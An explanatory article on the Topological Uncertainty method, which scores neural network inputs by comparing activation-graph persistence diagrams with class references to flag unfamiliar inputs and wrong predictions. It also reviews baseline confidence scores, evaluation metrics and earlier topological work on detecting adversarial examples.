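# Topological uncertainty scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions in neural networks

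## Why networks need a warning signal, and how warning signals are judged

A neural network classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or molecules, into a fixed list of classes. It returns a class for every input, even one that is unlike anything in its training data or belongs to no class on the list. The returned class alone doesn't show whether the answer is right, so engineers also compute a score and treat an extreme value as a reason to distrust the answer. *Topological Uncertainty* (Lacombe, Ike and colleagues, 2021) proposed a score based on topology, the branch of mathematics that studies how things connect. Whether this score is worth using depends on how well simpler scores already work and on which problem it is meant to detect.

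### What a classifier computes

Numbers pass through the network in layers. The first layer is the input, for example the 784 pixel values of a small grey image. Every later layer consists of units. Each unit multiplies every number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple function to the total. The result is the unit's activation. In the simplest design, every unit connects to every unit of the previous layer, and each connection has its own weight. Training adjusts the weights and biases in many small steps until the outputs match the known labels of the training inputs as closely as possible.

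The usual simple function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces a negative total with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. Suppose a unit with no bias receives the activations 2 and 1. If its weights are 1 and −3, the total is −1, so its activation is 0. If its weights are both 1, the total is 3, so its activation is 3.

The last layer has one unit per class. Its raw outputs $z_1, \dots, z_K$ are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

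$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Logits of (2, 1, 0) become probabilities of roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the class with the largest probability, here the first. The probabilities add up to one over the listed classes, which leaves no probability for "none of these".

### Unfamiliar, shifted and misread inputs

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, imagine a classifier that separates apes from bears. Any answer it gives for a meerkat or a house number is wrong. Such an image is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, one drawn from a different distribution than the training data. An ape of a breed missing from the training set is a shifted input. It also departs from the training data, but "ape" is still correct and the network may well return it. Blur, noise and a change of camera also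 produce shifted inputs. If the network labels an ordinary photograph of a familiar ape breed "bear", the error is a plain misclassification.

The literal definition of OOD also covers shifted inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, therefore distinguish semantic shift, which brings new classes, from covariate shift, which changes how inputs look but not their labels. Lacombe and colleagues test the two separately. In most experiments, "OOD" means inputs from new classes.

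A meerkat should always trigger an alarm if the network has no class for it. A scan from a new hospital should trigger one only if the network gets it wrong, since otherwise a doctor has to review a correct prediction unnecessarily. A misclassified photograph of a familiar ape may be detectable because it lies close to the border between two classes, even though it isn't foreign to the network. Jaeger and colleagues object that OOD benchmarks overlook these differences. The benchmarks grade a detector on whether it identifies inputs from outside the training distribution, so they penalize it for flagging a familiar but misclassified image, even though the stated purpose of most papers in the field is to catch the classifier's failures.

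### Two baseline scores

The standard comparison comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They used the largest softmax probability, called the softmax confidence, and treated a low value as a warning. This requires no extra computation because the network already produces the value. They posed error detection and OOD detection as related problems and tried the same score on both.

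Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, went one step back, to the logits. In its simplest form their energy score is

$$E(x) = -\log\left(e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}\right)$$

and a lower value counts as more familiar. The largest logit usually dominates the sum, so the energy is roughly minus the largest logit.

Inputs with logits (10, 0, 0) and (5, −5, −5) have the same softmax confidence, $e^{10}/(e^{10}+2)$, or about 0.9999. The second set of logits is the first with 5 subtracted from each, and subtracting the same constant from every logit doesn't change the softmax. It does change the energy, which is about −10 for the first input and −5 for the second, so the energy score ranks the second as less familiar.

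Liu and colleagues show that the logarithm of the softmax confidence equals the energy plus the largest logit. Familiar inputs tend to have a low energy and a high largest logit, so adding the two cancels part of the signal. In one example, a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, gave a confidence of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 to an unfamiliar image of a house number. The energies were further apart, at −11.19 and −7.11.

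One weakness in this argument is that the usual training loss does not enforce low energy on familiar inputs. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class, so it depends only on the softmax output and is identical for the logits (10, 0, 0) and (5, −5, −5), even though their energies differ. Liu and colleagues reply, in effect, that each training step raises the correct logit, which dominates the sum in the energy formula, so low energy on familiar inputs is a likely by-product of training.

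### Grading a detector

A detector flags every input whose score is beyond a chosen threshold. It misses more bad inputs if the threshold is hard to cross and produces more false alarms if it is easy to cross, so comparing detectors at one arbitrary threshold can mislead. Researchers mostly report two numbers instead.

When high scores are the warning, the AUROC is the probability that a random positive (a case to catch) scores above a random negative. Suppose a detector gives four OOD inputs, the positives, scores of 9, 7, 6 and 3, and four familiar inputs, the negatives, scores of 5, 4, 2 and 1. The OOD inputs at 9, 7 and 6 score above all four familiar inputs, and the one at 3 scores above two. The OOD input therefore scores higher in 14 of the 16 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 87.5%. Chance is 50%. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots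 the share of positives caught (the true positive rate, TPR) against the share of negatives flagged (the false positive rate, FPR) as the threshold changes, and the area under it equals the probability defined above.

The FPR at 95% TPR is the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the positives. With only four positives, the detector has to catch all four to reach 95%, so the threshold must drop to 3. At that threshold it also flags the familiar inputs at 5 and 4, which makes the FPR 50%. The one positive that scores 3 raises the FPR sharply but lowers the AUROC only a little.

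Papers differ on which inputs they count as positives. Liu and colleagues count the familiar ones, so their FPR is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar inputs. On the toy scores, a detector that accepts all four familiar inputs also accepts one OOD input, the one that scores 3, so the FPR is 25% instead of 50%. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that swapping the labels leaves the AUROC unchanged, provided one also reverses the sign of the score.

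Reversing only the sign of the score changes the AUROC from 87.5% to 12.5%. An AUROC near 0 therefore means that the score separates the two groups almost perfectly but is being read in the wrong direction, whereas a score with no information has an AUROC of 50%. Lacombe and colleagues report several AUROCs near 0 for softmax confidence on graph data. Reversing the score does not always solve the problem, because the direction that suits one kind of OOD input may be wrong for another, and a user does not know in advance which kind will arrive.

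The two measures also constrain each other, which helps in checking published figures. If the FPR at 95% TPR is 0, then 95% of the positives score above every negative. Even if the other 5% score below every negative, the AUROC is at least 95%. In an appendix, Lacombe and colleagues report an FPR of 0% and an AUROC of 64% for softmax confidence on the same test, in which a network trained on handwritten digits was shown pictures of clothing. At least one of those figures must be wrong.

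Neither measure reflects how rare the positives are. If 10 inputs in 10,000 are OOD, a detector with an FPR of 5% at 95% TPR catches nine or ten of them and raises about 500 false alarms.

### Confidence far from the training data

Softmax confidence does better by these measures than its reputation suggests. Hendrycks and Gimpel used it to separate right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 97% on MNIST (handwritten digits), 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on the harder CIFAR-100. When they fed random Gaussian noise to the digit classifier, its average confidence was 91%, which is far too high to be a believable probability. The AUROC for telling noise from digits was still 90% because real digits mostly got even higher confidence, so the ranking can be informative even when the confidence value is not.

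The ranking also breaks down elsewhere. Lacombe and colleagues illustrate this with the two-moons dataset, whose points form two interlocking crescents in the plane, one per class. A network they trained on it has confidence close to 0.5 in a thin strip along the boundary between the classes and close to 1 nearly everywhere else in the plane, including areas far from any training point.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this overconfidence is a general property of ReLU networks. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. A point moving away from the origin in a straight line enters, after some finite distance, a region that it never leaves. From then on, the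 gap between the largest logit and the rest grows linearly with distance, and softmax confidence tends to 1. With two classes and a gap equal to half the distance, confidence is 73% at distance 2, 99.3% at distance 10 and 99.995% at distance 20. The theorem holds for almost every direction, under the mild condition that no two logits share the same linear part within a region. Dividing all logits by a constant only postpones the effect. The energy score can also fail, because if the largest logit keeps growing, the energy keeps falling and the distant point is scored as increasingly familiar.

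It is less clear how much of this applies to images. Pixel values are bounded, so no image can be infinitely far from the training data, and Hein and colleagues state that the theorem does not directly apply. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, argue that low-dimensional illustrations are misleading. On image benchmarks, softmax confidence reaches an OOD AUROC of 75% to 99%. They attribute this to deep networks filtering for the features that distinguish their classes. Unfamiliar images mostly lack those features, so the final activations are small or combined in unusual ways, and confidence drops. The failures of softmax confidence in their experiments came more from overlap, where unfamiliar images land among the training images in the last layer, than from extrapolation. Li and colleagues produced a clear example of overlap by training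 a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showing it dogs. The training task did not require features that distinguish dogs from cats, and a score based on distance in the network's feature space reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

### One score for two jobs

Even the best possible scores for OOD detection and misclassification detection can disagree. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) compares the two. For OOD detection, the best score is the ratio $p_{\text{ood}}(x)/p_{\text{id}}(x)$, which is how likely the input is under the OOD distribution relative to the training distribution. No other score catches more OOD inputs at a given false-alarm rate. For rejecting likely errors, the best score is the expected loss of the prediction at that input. The ratio does not involve labels and the expected loss does not involve densities,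 so they need not agree. For example, a smudged digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 can be quite typical of the training data even though either label is about equally likely.

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, measured the conflict on 56 networks with the same architecture but different training recipes on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The detectors included KNN, which uses the distance to the nearest training inputs in the next-to-last layer, and GRAM, which uses activation statistics from shallow to deep layers. The figures are AUROCs in per cent.

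| Score | Right vs wrong predictions | Correctly classified vs OOD | Misclassified vs OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 84.75 | 90.72 | 67.70 |
| KNN | 63.15 | 89.13 | 83.96 |
| GRAM | 50.03 | 89.67 | 89.66 |

Softmax confidence drops on the network's own mistakes as well as on unfamiliar inputs, which makes it useful for detecting errors but worse at OOD detection. GRAM scores right and wrong predictions alike, which is ideal for pure OOD detection but leaves it at chance when the task is to find mistakes. The topological score is also computed from internal activations, so good OOD results would not be evidence that it finds misclassifications. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022), a benchmark across many kinds of medical image, also found that performance on OOD detection is not a reliable proxy for performance on misclassification detection.

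Within a single architecture, a training choice can improve the detection of unfamiliar inputs while worsening the detection of wrong predictions. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained one network on CIFAR-100 normally and another with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. CutMix improved the detection of unfamiliar digit images but made the network's confidence worse at identifying its own errors. They propose using two scores with separate thresholds, one for whether the input is familiar and one for whether to trust the label. Jaeger and colleagues instead used a single ranking across shifted inputs, new classes and ordinary errors, and plain softmax confidence performed best overall. Newer scores therefore have a stronger baseline to beat than their OOD results suggest.

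A topological uncertainty score is based on how strongly an input activates each connection in the network, rather than on the logits. The method summarizes each layer's pattern of activation as a short list of numbers, measures how far these lists are from the average lists for training inputs assigned the same class, and treats a large distance as a warning.

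## 2017 to 2019: turning a network into weighted graphs and persistence diagrams

A graph is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) joining some of them, and a weighted graph has a number on every edge. A neural network fits this description, with units as vertices and connections as edges, so it can be studied with topological data analysis, which summarizes shapes by features such as connected pieces and loops. In their survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis*, Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera (2023) found more published work on hidden and output units than on any other part of the subject.

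Two groups developed the parts of the later uncertainty score. In *Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology*, Gebhart and Schrater (2017) represented the whole network as a single graph and weighted each connection by how strongly one particular input activates it. In *Neural Persistence*, Rieck, Togninalli and colleagues (2018) built a separate graph for each layer, using the trained weights and no inputs.

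### One input, one layer, one graph

Two kinds of weight are involved. The connection weight $W(i,j)$ is the number that training has fixed for the connection from unit $i$ to unit $j$. The edge weight is a number in the graph, and it also depends on the input. If $x(i)$ is the activation of unit $i$, the edge weight is

$$|W(i,j)\cdot x(i)|$$

This is the size of unit $i$'s contribution to the total at unit $j$. Gebhart and Schrater take the absolute value because a large negative contribution affects the next layer as much as a large positive one. They leave the bias out of this calculation.

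Take a layer with two input units, A and B, and two output units, C and D. The connection weights, with one row per input unit, are

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\1&4\end{pmatrix}$$

and the current input gives A an activation of 3 and B an activation of 1. The edge A–C then has weight 6, A–D has 3, B–C has 1 and B–D has 4. The largest connection weight belongs to B–D, but the heaviest edge is A–C because A is three times as active as B. If the activations were (1, 3) instead, the same four edges would weigh 2, 1, 3 and 12.

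This graph is bipartite because every edge runs from an input unit to an output unit, and complete because every input unit connects to every output unit. In a convolutional layer, a small grid of weights (a filter) slides across the image, so each output unit connects only to the patch under the filter. Gebhart and Schrater draw an edge for each of these connections and reuse the filter's weights at each position.

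### Adding edges from the heaviest down

Even a small layer has too many edges to compare one by one, so the next step condenses the graph using a filtration. The filtration starts with all the vertices and no edges, then adds the edges one at a time from heaviest to lightest. Whenever an edge joins two previously separate pieces, one records its weight. This process covers every cutoff in order, whereas counting the connected pieces formed by edges above a single cutoff would give a result that depends on the cutoff chosen.

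| Edge added | Edge weight | What happens | Pieces left |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | all four units are separate | 4 |
| A–C | 6 | A and C merge | 3 |
| B–D | 4 | B and D merge | 2 |
| A–D | 3 | the two pairs merge | 1 |
| B–C | 1 | a loop closes | 1 |

The recorded weights, {6, 4, 3}, are the layer's persistence diagram for this input. The edge of weight 1 is not recorded because it merges no components: the two units it joins are already connected through A–C, A–D and B–D. With the activations (1, 3), the diagram would be {12, 3, 2}.

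The list is called a diagram because, in general, each feature of a filtration gets two numbers, the threshold at which it appears and the threshold at which it disappears, and these pairs are plotted as points in the plane. Here all the pieces appear at the start, so the first number is the same for all of them and Lacombe and colleagues discard it. Gebhart, Schrater and Hylton (2019) use a different convention in *Characterizing the Shape of Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks*, the follow-up to the 2017 paper. They add a unit only when its heaviest edge arrives, so pieces can appear at different thresholds and the diagrams need both coordinates. For example, the pair B–D appears at 4 and merges into an older piece at 3, which gives it a lifetime of 1.

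### Why the list comes from a maximum spanning tree

A spanning tree of a graph is a set of edges that connects all the vertices without forming a loop. The example graph has four edges in a single ring, so removing any one of them leaves a spanning tree. The four possible trees have total weights of 13, 11, 10 and 8. Removing the edge of weight 1 gives the largest total and leaves edges of weight 6, 4 and 3, the same weights as in the diagram.

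This holds for every connected graph. Kruskal's algorithm, the standard way to build a maximum spanning tree, goes through the edges from heaviest to lightest and accepts an edge only if its two ends are not yet connected. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, a 2026 paper on the similarity of different networks' internal representations, proves that the accepted edges are exactly the ones that cause merges. The proof compares two graphs, one with all the edges so far and one with only the accepted edges. Both start with no edges, so their connected pieces are the same. If the next edge joins two pieces, both graphs gain it and the same pieces merge. If its ends are already connected, only the first graph gains it, and the pieces don't change in either graph. The pieces therefore match at every step, and an edge merges two of them exactly when the algorithm accepts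 it.

The accepted edges also have the largest possible total. *Extra pearls in graph theory* (2018) proves the matching result for the minimum tree, and the same argument works in reverse. If a spanning tree does not have the largest total, swapping one of its edges, $e$, for some heavier edge, $f$, must give a spanning tree with a larger total. Suppose Kruskal's tree allowed such a swap. Since $f$ is heavier than $e$, the algorithm considered and rejected $f$ before it reached $e$, so the edges accepted by then already connected the two ends of $f$. Those edges are still in the tree after $e$ is removed, so adding $f$ closes a loop and the result is not a tree.

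The equivalence was known well before anyone used it on activations. Lacombe and colleagues cite a proof from *TopoMap* (Doraiswamy, Tierny and colleagues, 2020), which presents a method for drawing high-dimensional data in the plane. In that method, the vertices are data points and the filtration joins the closest points first, which gives a minimum spanning tree. *Untangling Force-Directed Layouts Using Persistent Homology* (2022), a paper on drawing networks, adds the heaviest edges first and treats each edge of the maximum spanning tree as one merge.

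A layer with $m$ input units and $n$ output units starts as $m+n$ pieces and ends as one. Each merge reduces the number of pieces by one, so there are $m+n-1$ merges and the same number of entries in the list, which is 3 in the example. This length doesn't depend on the input, provided edges of weight zero stay in the graph. If B had an activation of 0, both of its edges would weigh 0 and the diagram would be {6, 3, 0}. Keeping these edges matters for ReLU networks, in which many units are inactive for any given input.

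For a layer with 784 input units and 512 output units, the diagram reduces 401,408 edge weights to 1,295 numbers. Lacombe and colleagues extracted the tree for a layer of this size in about 0.03 seconds on a laptop processor, but loading the edge weights into their topology software took up to 0.9 seconds. A better data format would therefore remove most of the running time.

### Leaving out the loops

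A bipartite graph has no triangles, because each edge crosses to the other side and a path therefore needs an even number of steps to return to its starting point. It can have longer loops, such as the ring A–C–B–D, which has length four. Larger layers contain many such rings. In a complete layer, $(m-1)(n-1)$ edges close a loop when they are added, or 400,113 of the 401,408 edges above.

Persistent homology, the general theory behind these diagrams, tracks loops and higher-dimensional holes as well as connected pieces, so ignoring them is a choice. Gebhart and Schrater computed the loops in a network with a convolutional layer and found them of little use for detecting attacks. In most applications, a loop appears at one threshold and disappears at another, when triangles fill it in. Without triangles, nearly every loop lasts to the end of the filtration, so its lifetime reflects only when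 it appeared. Gebhart and Schrater were also unsure what a persistent loop would mean in a network that passes information in one direction, and comparing the diagrams took more computation because of the extra points.

Rieck and colleagues likewise kept only connected pieces, which they considered easier to interpret and quick to compute. Loops would probably also add little topological information. In a layer without triangles, the thresholds at which loops appear are just the weights of the edges outside the tree, so including them would restore the full list of edge weights, with the tree's edges marked. That list might still help detect unfamiliar inputs, but it would no longer be a short summary.

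### Detecting adversarial examples

Gebhart and Schrater developed their graphs to detect adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to make the network misclassify them. Their network had one convolutional and two fully connected layers and classified 98.7% of MNIST digits correctly. They altered each of 50 digits in nine ways, one for each wrong class, to make 450 adversarial images. They tested the detectors on these images and 450 unaltered digits, and used another 550 unaltered digits to learn what normal activity looks like.

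The graph for a single image was very large, with about 25.7 million connections in the larger fully connected layer alone, so they kept only the heaviest 1% of edges in each layer. They applied this cutoff to each layer separately because edge weights were generally higher in the convolutional layer than in the others. They then ran the filtration on the remaining graph, kept the pieces whose lifetime exceeded a threshold, and called the units and edges of those pieces a persistent subgraph.

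Four detectors used this subgraph. One counted its edges, another averaged their weights, and the other two compared its units with those that typically appear for each digit class. The table gives each detector's best accuracy, in per cent, against a weaker attack and against a stronger one that made larger changes to produce confident misclassifications. Half the images were adversarial, so guessing would score 50%.

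| Detector | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Number of edges | 96.9 | 98.4 |
| Average edge weight | 93.1 | 95.0 |
| Average match over all classes | 88.5 | 93.8 |
| Best-matching class | 86.4 | 92.5 |

Against the weaker attack, edge counting missed 10 of the 450 adversarial images and wrongly flagged 18 of the 450 unaltered ones. Against the stronger attack it missed none and wrongly flagged 14.

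These results are good, but they depend heavily on the lifetime threshold. When the threshold dropped from 0.1 to 0.05, the accuracy of edge counting fell from 96.9% to 81.6%, and it missed 158 of the 450 attacks. The average match fell from 88.5% to 47.8%, slightly worse than guessing. Gebhart and Schrater report results for several thresholds on the same test images, and the table above shows the best of them. A real defender would have to choose the threshold before seeing the attack. The 450 adversarial images also come from only 50 digits, so they are less varied than images made from 450 different digits would be.

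They also wrote that they could not imagine an attacker with full knowledge of the network substantially weakening the detectors. They did not test this, and it was a bold claim given that they cited a review in which such attackers had got past ten earlier detection methods.

The best-matching-class detector had the lowest accuracy of the four, but it most resembles the later uncertainty score. For each digit class, Gebhart and Schrater ranked the units by how often they appeared in the persistent subgraphs of unaltered training images. They then found the class whose ranking best matched a new image and flagged the image if the network had predicted a different class. Topological Uncertainty also compares a new input with what is typical of a class, but it uses reference diagrams instead of ranked units. This loses information, because two inputs can produce similar diagrams through entirely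 different units. Gebhart and Schrater had noticed this problem and matched units for that reason.

In 2019, Gebhart and colleagues studied how adversarial changes to an image affect the inside of a network. They trained two four-layer networks each on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), one with ReLU and one with the older sigmoid function, and a larger network on CIFAR-10. They then trained a separate, simple classifier on the persistent subgraphs of unaltered images and tested it on the subgraphs of 2,000 adversarial ones. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, this classifier recovered the true class for 70.3% to 83.4% of the adversarial images. The attack had succeeded on all of these images, so the networks themselves classified none of them correctly.

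Gebhart and colleagues conclude that an adversarial change leaves most of the original image's activity in place and diverts it late in the network. This is supported by the edges that appeared only after the attack, which did not resemble the edges typical of the attacker's target class. The recovery rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because the graph includes the input layer, where an adversarial 3 still has nearly the same pixels as an ordinary 3. A classifier could recover the class largely from the edges leaving that layer, whatever happened in later layers.

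One of their smaller results matters more for later work because it uses only the diagrams. For most adversarial images in one of the sigmoid networks, the distance between the diagrams of the original and altered images grew almost in proportion to the largest change in any pixel. The numbers in a diagram therefore reflect changes in the input, even without a record of which units produced them.

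The main obstacle was the amount of computation required. Even after Gebhart and Schrater discarded 99% of the edges, the graph for each image had tens to hundreds of thousands of elements. *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks* (2022), which builds on their work, described the method as too computationally demanding for larger networks. It also criticized them for finding differences between normal and adversarial graphs without explaining those differences.

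### Neural persistence

Rieck and colleagues wanted a measure of a network's structural complexity that needs no input data. They took the absolute value of every connection weight and divided it by the largest one in the network, so that all edge weights lie between 0 and 1. They then ran the same heaviest-first filtration on each layer separately. Every piece appears at 1, and a piece that merges at edge weight $w$ has a lifetime, or persistence, of $1-w$. Neural persistence combines these lifetimes into a single number. Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*, write it directly in terms of the maximum spanning tree:

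$$\mathrm{NP}_p=\Bigl(1+\sum_{w\in\text{tree}}(1-w)^p\Bigr)^{1/p}$$

The extra 1 stands for the last piece, which never merges. With $p=2$, the usual choice, the formula gives the Euclidean length of the vector of lifetimes. Dividing by $(m+n-1)^{1/p}$ makes layers of different sizes comparable, and averaging the results over all layers gives the value for the network.

Suppose the example layer were a whole network. Without activations, its scaled edge weights are 0.5 for A–C, 0.25 for A–D, 0.25 for B–C and 1 for B–D. The filtration adds B–D and then A–C. The two remaining edges tie at 0.25 and either would complete the tree, so the tree isn't unique, but its list of weights is {1, 0.5, 0.25} either way. *TopoSteer* (2026), which uses spanning trees to choose which layers to steer in a language model, states the general rule that ties can change the tree but never its list of weights. The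 lifetimes are 0, 0.5 and 0.75, so neural persistence is $\sqrt{1+0+0.25+0.5625}$, or about 1.35, and about 0.78 after dividing by $\sqrt{3}$. A high value means that most units connect to the rest only through edges much weaker than the strongest one in the network.

Rieck and colleagues first checked whether techniques known to help training change neural persistence. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 650 units on MNIST, 50 times per setting. Neural persistence was higher with batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, and higher still with dropout, which switches off random units at each training step. Dropout also raised test accuracy.

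Rieck and colleagues mainly used neural persistence to decide when to stop training. Networks that train for too long begin to fit accidental details of the training set. The usual remedy is to set some labelled data aside and stop when the error on it no longer falls. Rieck and colleagues instead stopped when neural persistence no longer rose, which leaves all the labelled data available for training. They compared the two rules on Fashion-MNIST under 625 combinations of settings. Their rule stopped about half an epoch earlier on average (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and lost 0.08% in accuracy. A cruder version that used the size of all the weights in the network, rather than only those in the tree, never triggered a stop, so selecting the tree's edges mattered, at least for this purpose.

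The rule was less dependable elsewhere. On CIFAR-10, which fully connected networks learn poorly, training sometimes ran up to 15 epochs longer than under the usual rule, out of a maximum of 80. On a convolutional layer, stopping early with the rule reduced accuracy by up to 4% and never improved it.

The value of neural persistence also doesn't indicate how accurate a network is. Rieck and colleagues chose starting weights that gave untrained networks a value of about 0.90, compared with 0.38 for ordinary starting weights. Both kinds of network had chance accuracy on a ten-class problem, about 10%. Among the networks that began high and finished training with values between 0.90 and 0.95, accuracy ranged from 9.8% to 86.3%. Only the change in value during training was informative, and they based their stopping rule on it. Girrbach and colleagues later argued that in deep networks the measure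 mostly reflects how widely the weights vary.

### Activations, one layer at a time

Neural persistence assigns one value to a trained network, so it can't distinguish a familiar input from an unfamiliar one. Gebhart and Schrater's graphs change with the input, but they are very large, and a single filtration has to cover layers whose edge weights differ in scale. In 2021, Lacombe and colleagues combined the two approaches by keeping the edge weight $|W(i,j)\cdot x(i)|$ and building a separate graph for each layer, as Rieck and colleagues had done.

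In a network with 784 input units, 512 hidden units and 10 outputs, this gives a list of 1,295 numbers and a list of 521 for every input. Unlike a whole-network graph, separate graphs can't show a connected piece that spans several layers. But each layer's list has the same length for every input, and the entries line up from largest to smallest. Rieck and colleagues reduced each list to a single total. Lacombe and colleagues kept the whole list to measure its distance from the average list of a class.

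## 2021: how the Topological Uncertainty score is computed

Topological Uncertainty (TU) works on a trained classifier and requires only the network and its training inputs. It doesn't need labels because Lacombe and colleagues group the inputs by the class the network predicts for them. It also doesn't need examples of unfamiliar inputs, which some other detectors use during training.

The method has two passes. The training pass runs once and stores a record of each layer's typical activity for each class. The test pass then compares each new input with that record.

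Lacombe and colleagues had model marketplaces in mind, where a customer gets a trained network, knows little about its training and would rather not retrain it. The customer may not have the training inputs either, but the seller could run the training pass and supply the results, which take up little space. For a network with 784 input units, 512 hidden units and 10 outputs, the stored diagrams for all ten classes contain 18,160 numbers, while the network has about 407,000 connection weights.

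### The training pass

1. Feed a training input to the network, and record the activations in every layer and the predicted class.
2. For each layer, build the activation graph, with edge weights $|W(i,j)\cdot x(i)|$.
3. Reduce each graph to its persistence diagram, the sorted edge weights of its maximum spanning tree.
4. Once every training input has its diagrams, average them position by position, separately for each layer and each predicted class. The averages are the reference diagrams.
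5. Score every training input as in the test pass below, and choose a threshold from these scores.

Suppose the network assigns two training inputs to the same class, and their diagrams for a layer with two input and two output units are {6, 5, 1} and {4, 3, 1}. The reference diagram is {5, 4, 1}. (These are round numbers for easy arithmetic. The particular weights of the layer in the earlier example could not produce exactly these two lists.)

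In their survey, Ballester and colleagues describe step 4 as grouping the training inputs by true label instead of predicted label. The two versions agree if the network classifies all its training inputs correctly. If it labels a photograph of a cat "dog", the photograph contributes to the dog reference in the original method and to the cat reference in the survey's version. The original grouping is consistent with how the method treats a new input, which has only a predicted class.

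However, the original grouping makes wrong predictions harder to catch, because misclassified training inputs shift the reference towards the activity that accompanies the mistake. The shift is small when the network makes few mistakes. Lacombe and colleagues' network was only about 78% accurate on COX2, a set of 467 molecules. If its accuracy on the training molecules was similar, more than a fifth of them went into the reference of the wrong class.

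### The test pass

1. Feed the new input $x$ to the network and compute its diagram $D_\ell(x)$ for each layer $\ell$, as in steps 1 to 3 above.
2. Look up the reference diagrams $\overline{D}_{\ell,k(x)}$ of the predicted class $k(x)$.
3. In each layer, measure the distance between the input's diagram and the reference diagram.
4. Average the distances over the layers. The result is the input's TU.
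5. Raise a warning if the TU exceeds the threshold.

For two sorted lists of length $N$, the distance is the root mean square of the differences between their entries:

$$\mathrm{Dist}(D,D')=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w_i-w'_i)^2}$$

If the method builds graphs for $L$ layers, the score is

$$\mathrm{TU}(x)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\mathrm{Dist}\bigl(D_\ell(x),\,\overline{D}_{\ell,k(x)}\bigr)$$

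The input from the earlier example had the diagram {6, 4, 3}. Its entries differ from the reference {5, 4, 1} by 1, 0 and 2. The squares of these differences add up to 5, so the distance is the square root of 5/3, or about 1.29. If the distance in the network's only other layer were 0.5, the TU would be the average of the two distances, about 0.90.

The published formula sums over $L$ graphs, but the method as described yields only $L-1$. Lacombe and colleagues count the final softmax among their $L$ steps, and the softmax has no connection weights and therefore no graph. Dividing by the wrong number would multiply every score by the same factor, so the ranking of inputs would not change.

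Dividing by $N$ inside the distance prevents a layer from counting more just because it has more units, but it doesn't correct for the size of the edge weights. If one layer's edge weights are typically ten times as large as another's, its distances will tend to be about ten times as large too and will dominate the average.

To set the threshold, Lacombe and colleagues choose a fraction $q$ and find the $q$-th quantile of the training scores, the value that separates the lowest fraction $q$ from the rest. They flag any new input whose TU exceeds it. If ten training inputs score 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 1.1, then setting $q$ to 90% gives a threshold of 0.8, and the new input at 0.90 triggers a warning. About one familiar input in ten should also trigger one. The same threshold applies to every class, so a class with unusually varied inputs will produce more false alarms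 than other classes.

The real false-alarm rate may be higher than the rate set by the quantile. Each reference diagram is an average of training diagrams, so it lies slightly closer to them than to diagrams of new inputs of the same kind. If a class has $M$ training inputs that vary independently, the expected squared distance from the reference is $(M+1)/(M-1)$ times as large for a new input as for a training input. That factor is 3 for two training inputs but only about 1.02 for a hundred, so it rarely matters. Overfitting could matter more, because the weights were fitted to the training inputs and the network may react differently to others. Setting aside some familiar inputs and taking the quantile of their scores would avoid both problems.

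### Why the distance compares sorted entries

A persistence diagram is an unordered collection of points, so measuring the distance between two diagrams requires matching the points in one to the points in the other. The standard choice is the matching with the smallest total distance between paired points. Two lists of 1,295 numbers have too many possible matchings to try them all (the count has more than 3,000 digits). But when the points lie on a line, the best matching pairs the largest with the largest, the second largest with the second largest, and so on.

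The proof considers two pairs that cross. Let $x<x'$ be two numbers in one list and $y<y'$ two numbers in the other, and suppose a matching pairs $x$ with $y'$ and $x'$ with $y$. Uncrossing them reduces the total squared difference by

$$(x-y')^2+(x'-y)^2-(x-y)^2-(x'-y')^2=2(x'-x)(y'-y)$$

Both factors on the right are positive, so uncrossing always lowers the total squared difference. There are finitely many matchings, so repeated uncrossing must stop, and it stops only when no pairs cross, which means the matching follows the sorted order. For {6, 4, 3} and {5, 4, 1}, the six possible matchings have total squared differences of 5, 9, 11, 17, 27 and 29, and the sorted matching gives 5.

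The textbook *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) proves the same result for any strictly convex cost function, including every power of the absolute difference greater than 1. With absolute differences themselves, the sorted matching is still optimal, but other matchings can tie with it. For example, matching 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 gives a total of 4, as does matching 1 with 4 and 2 with 3. With squared differences, the totals are 8 and 10, respectively.

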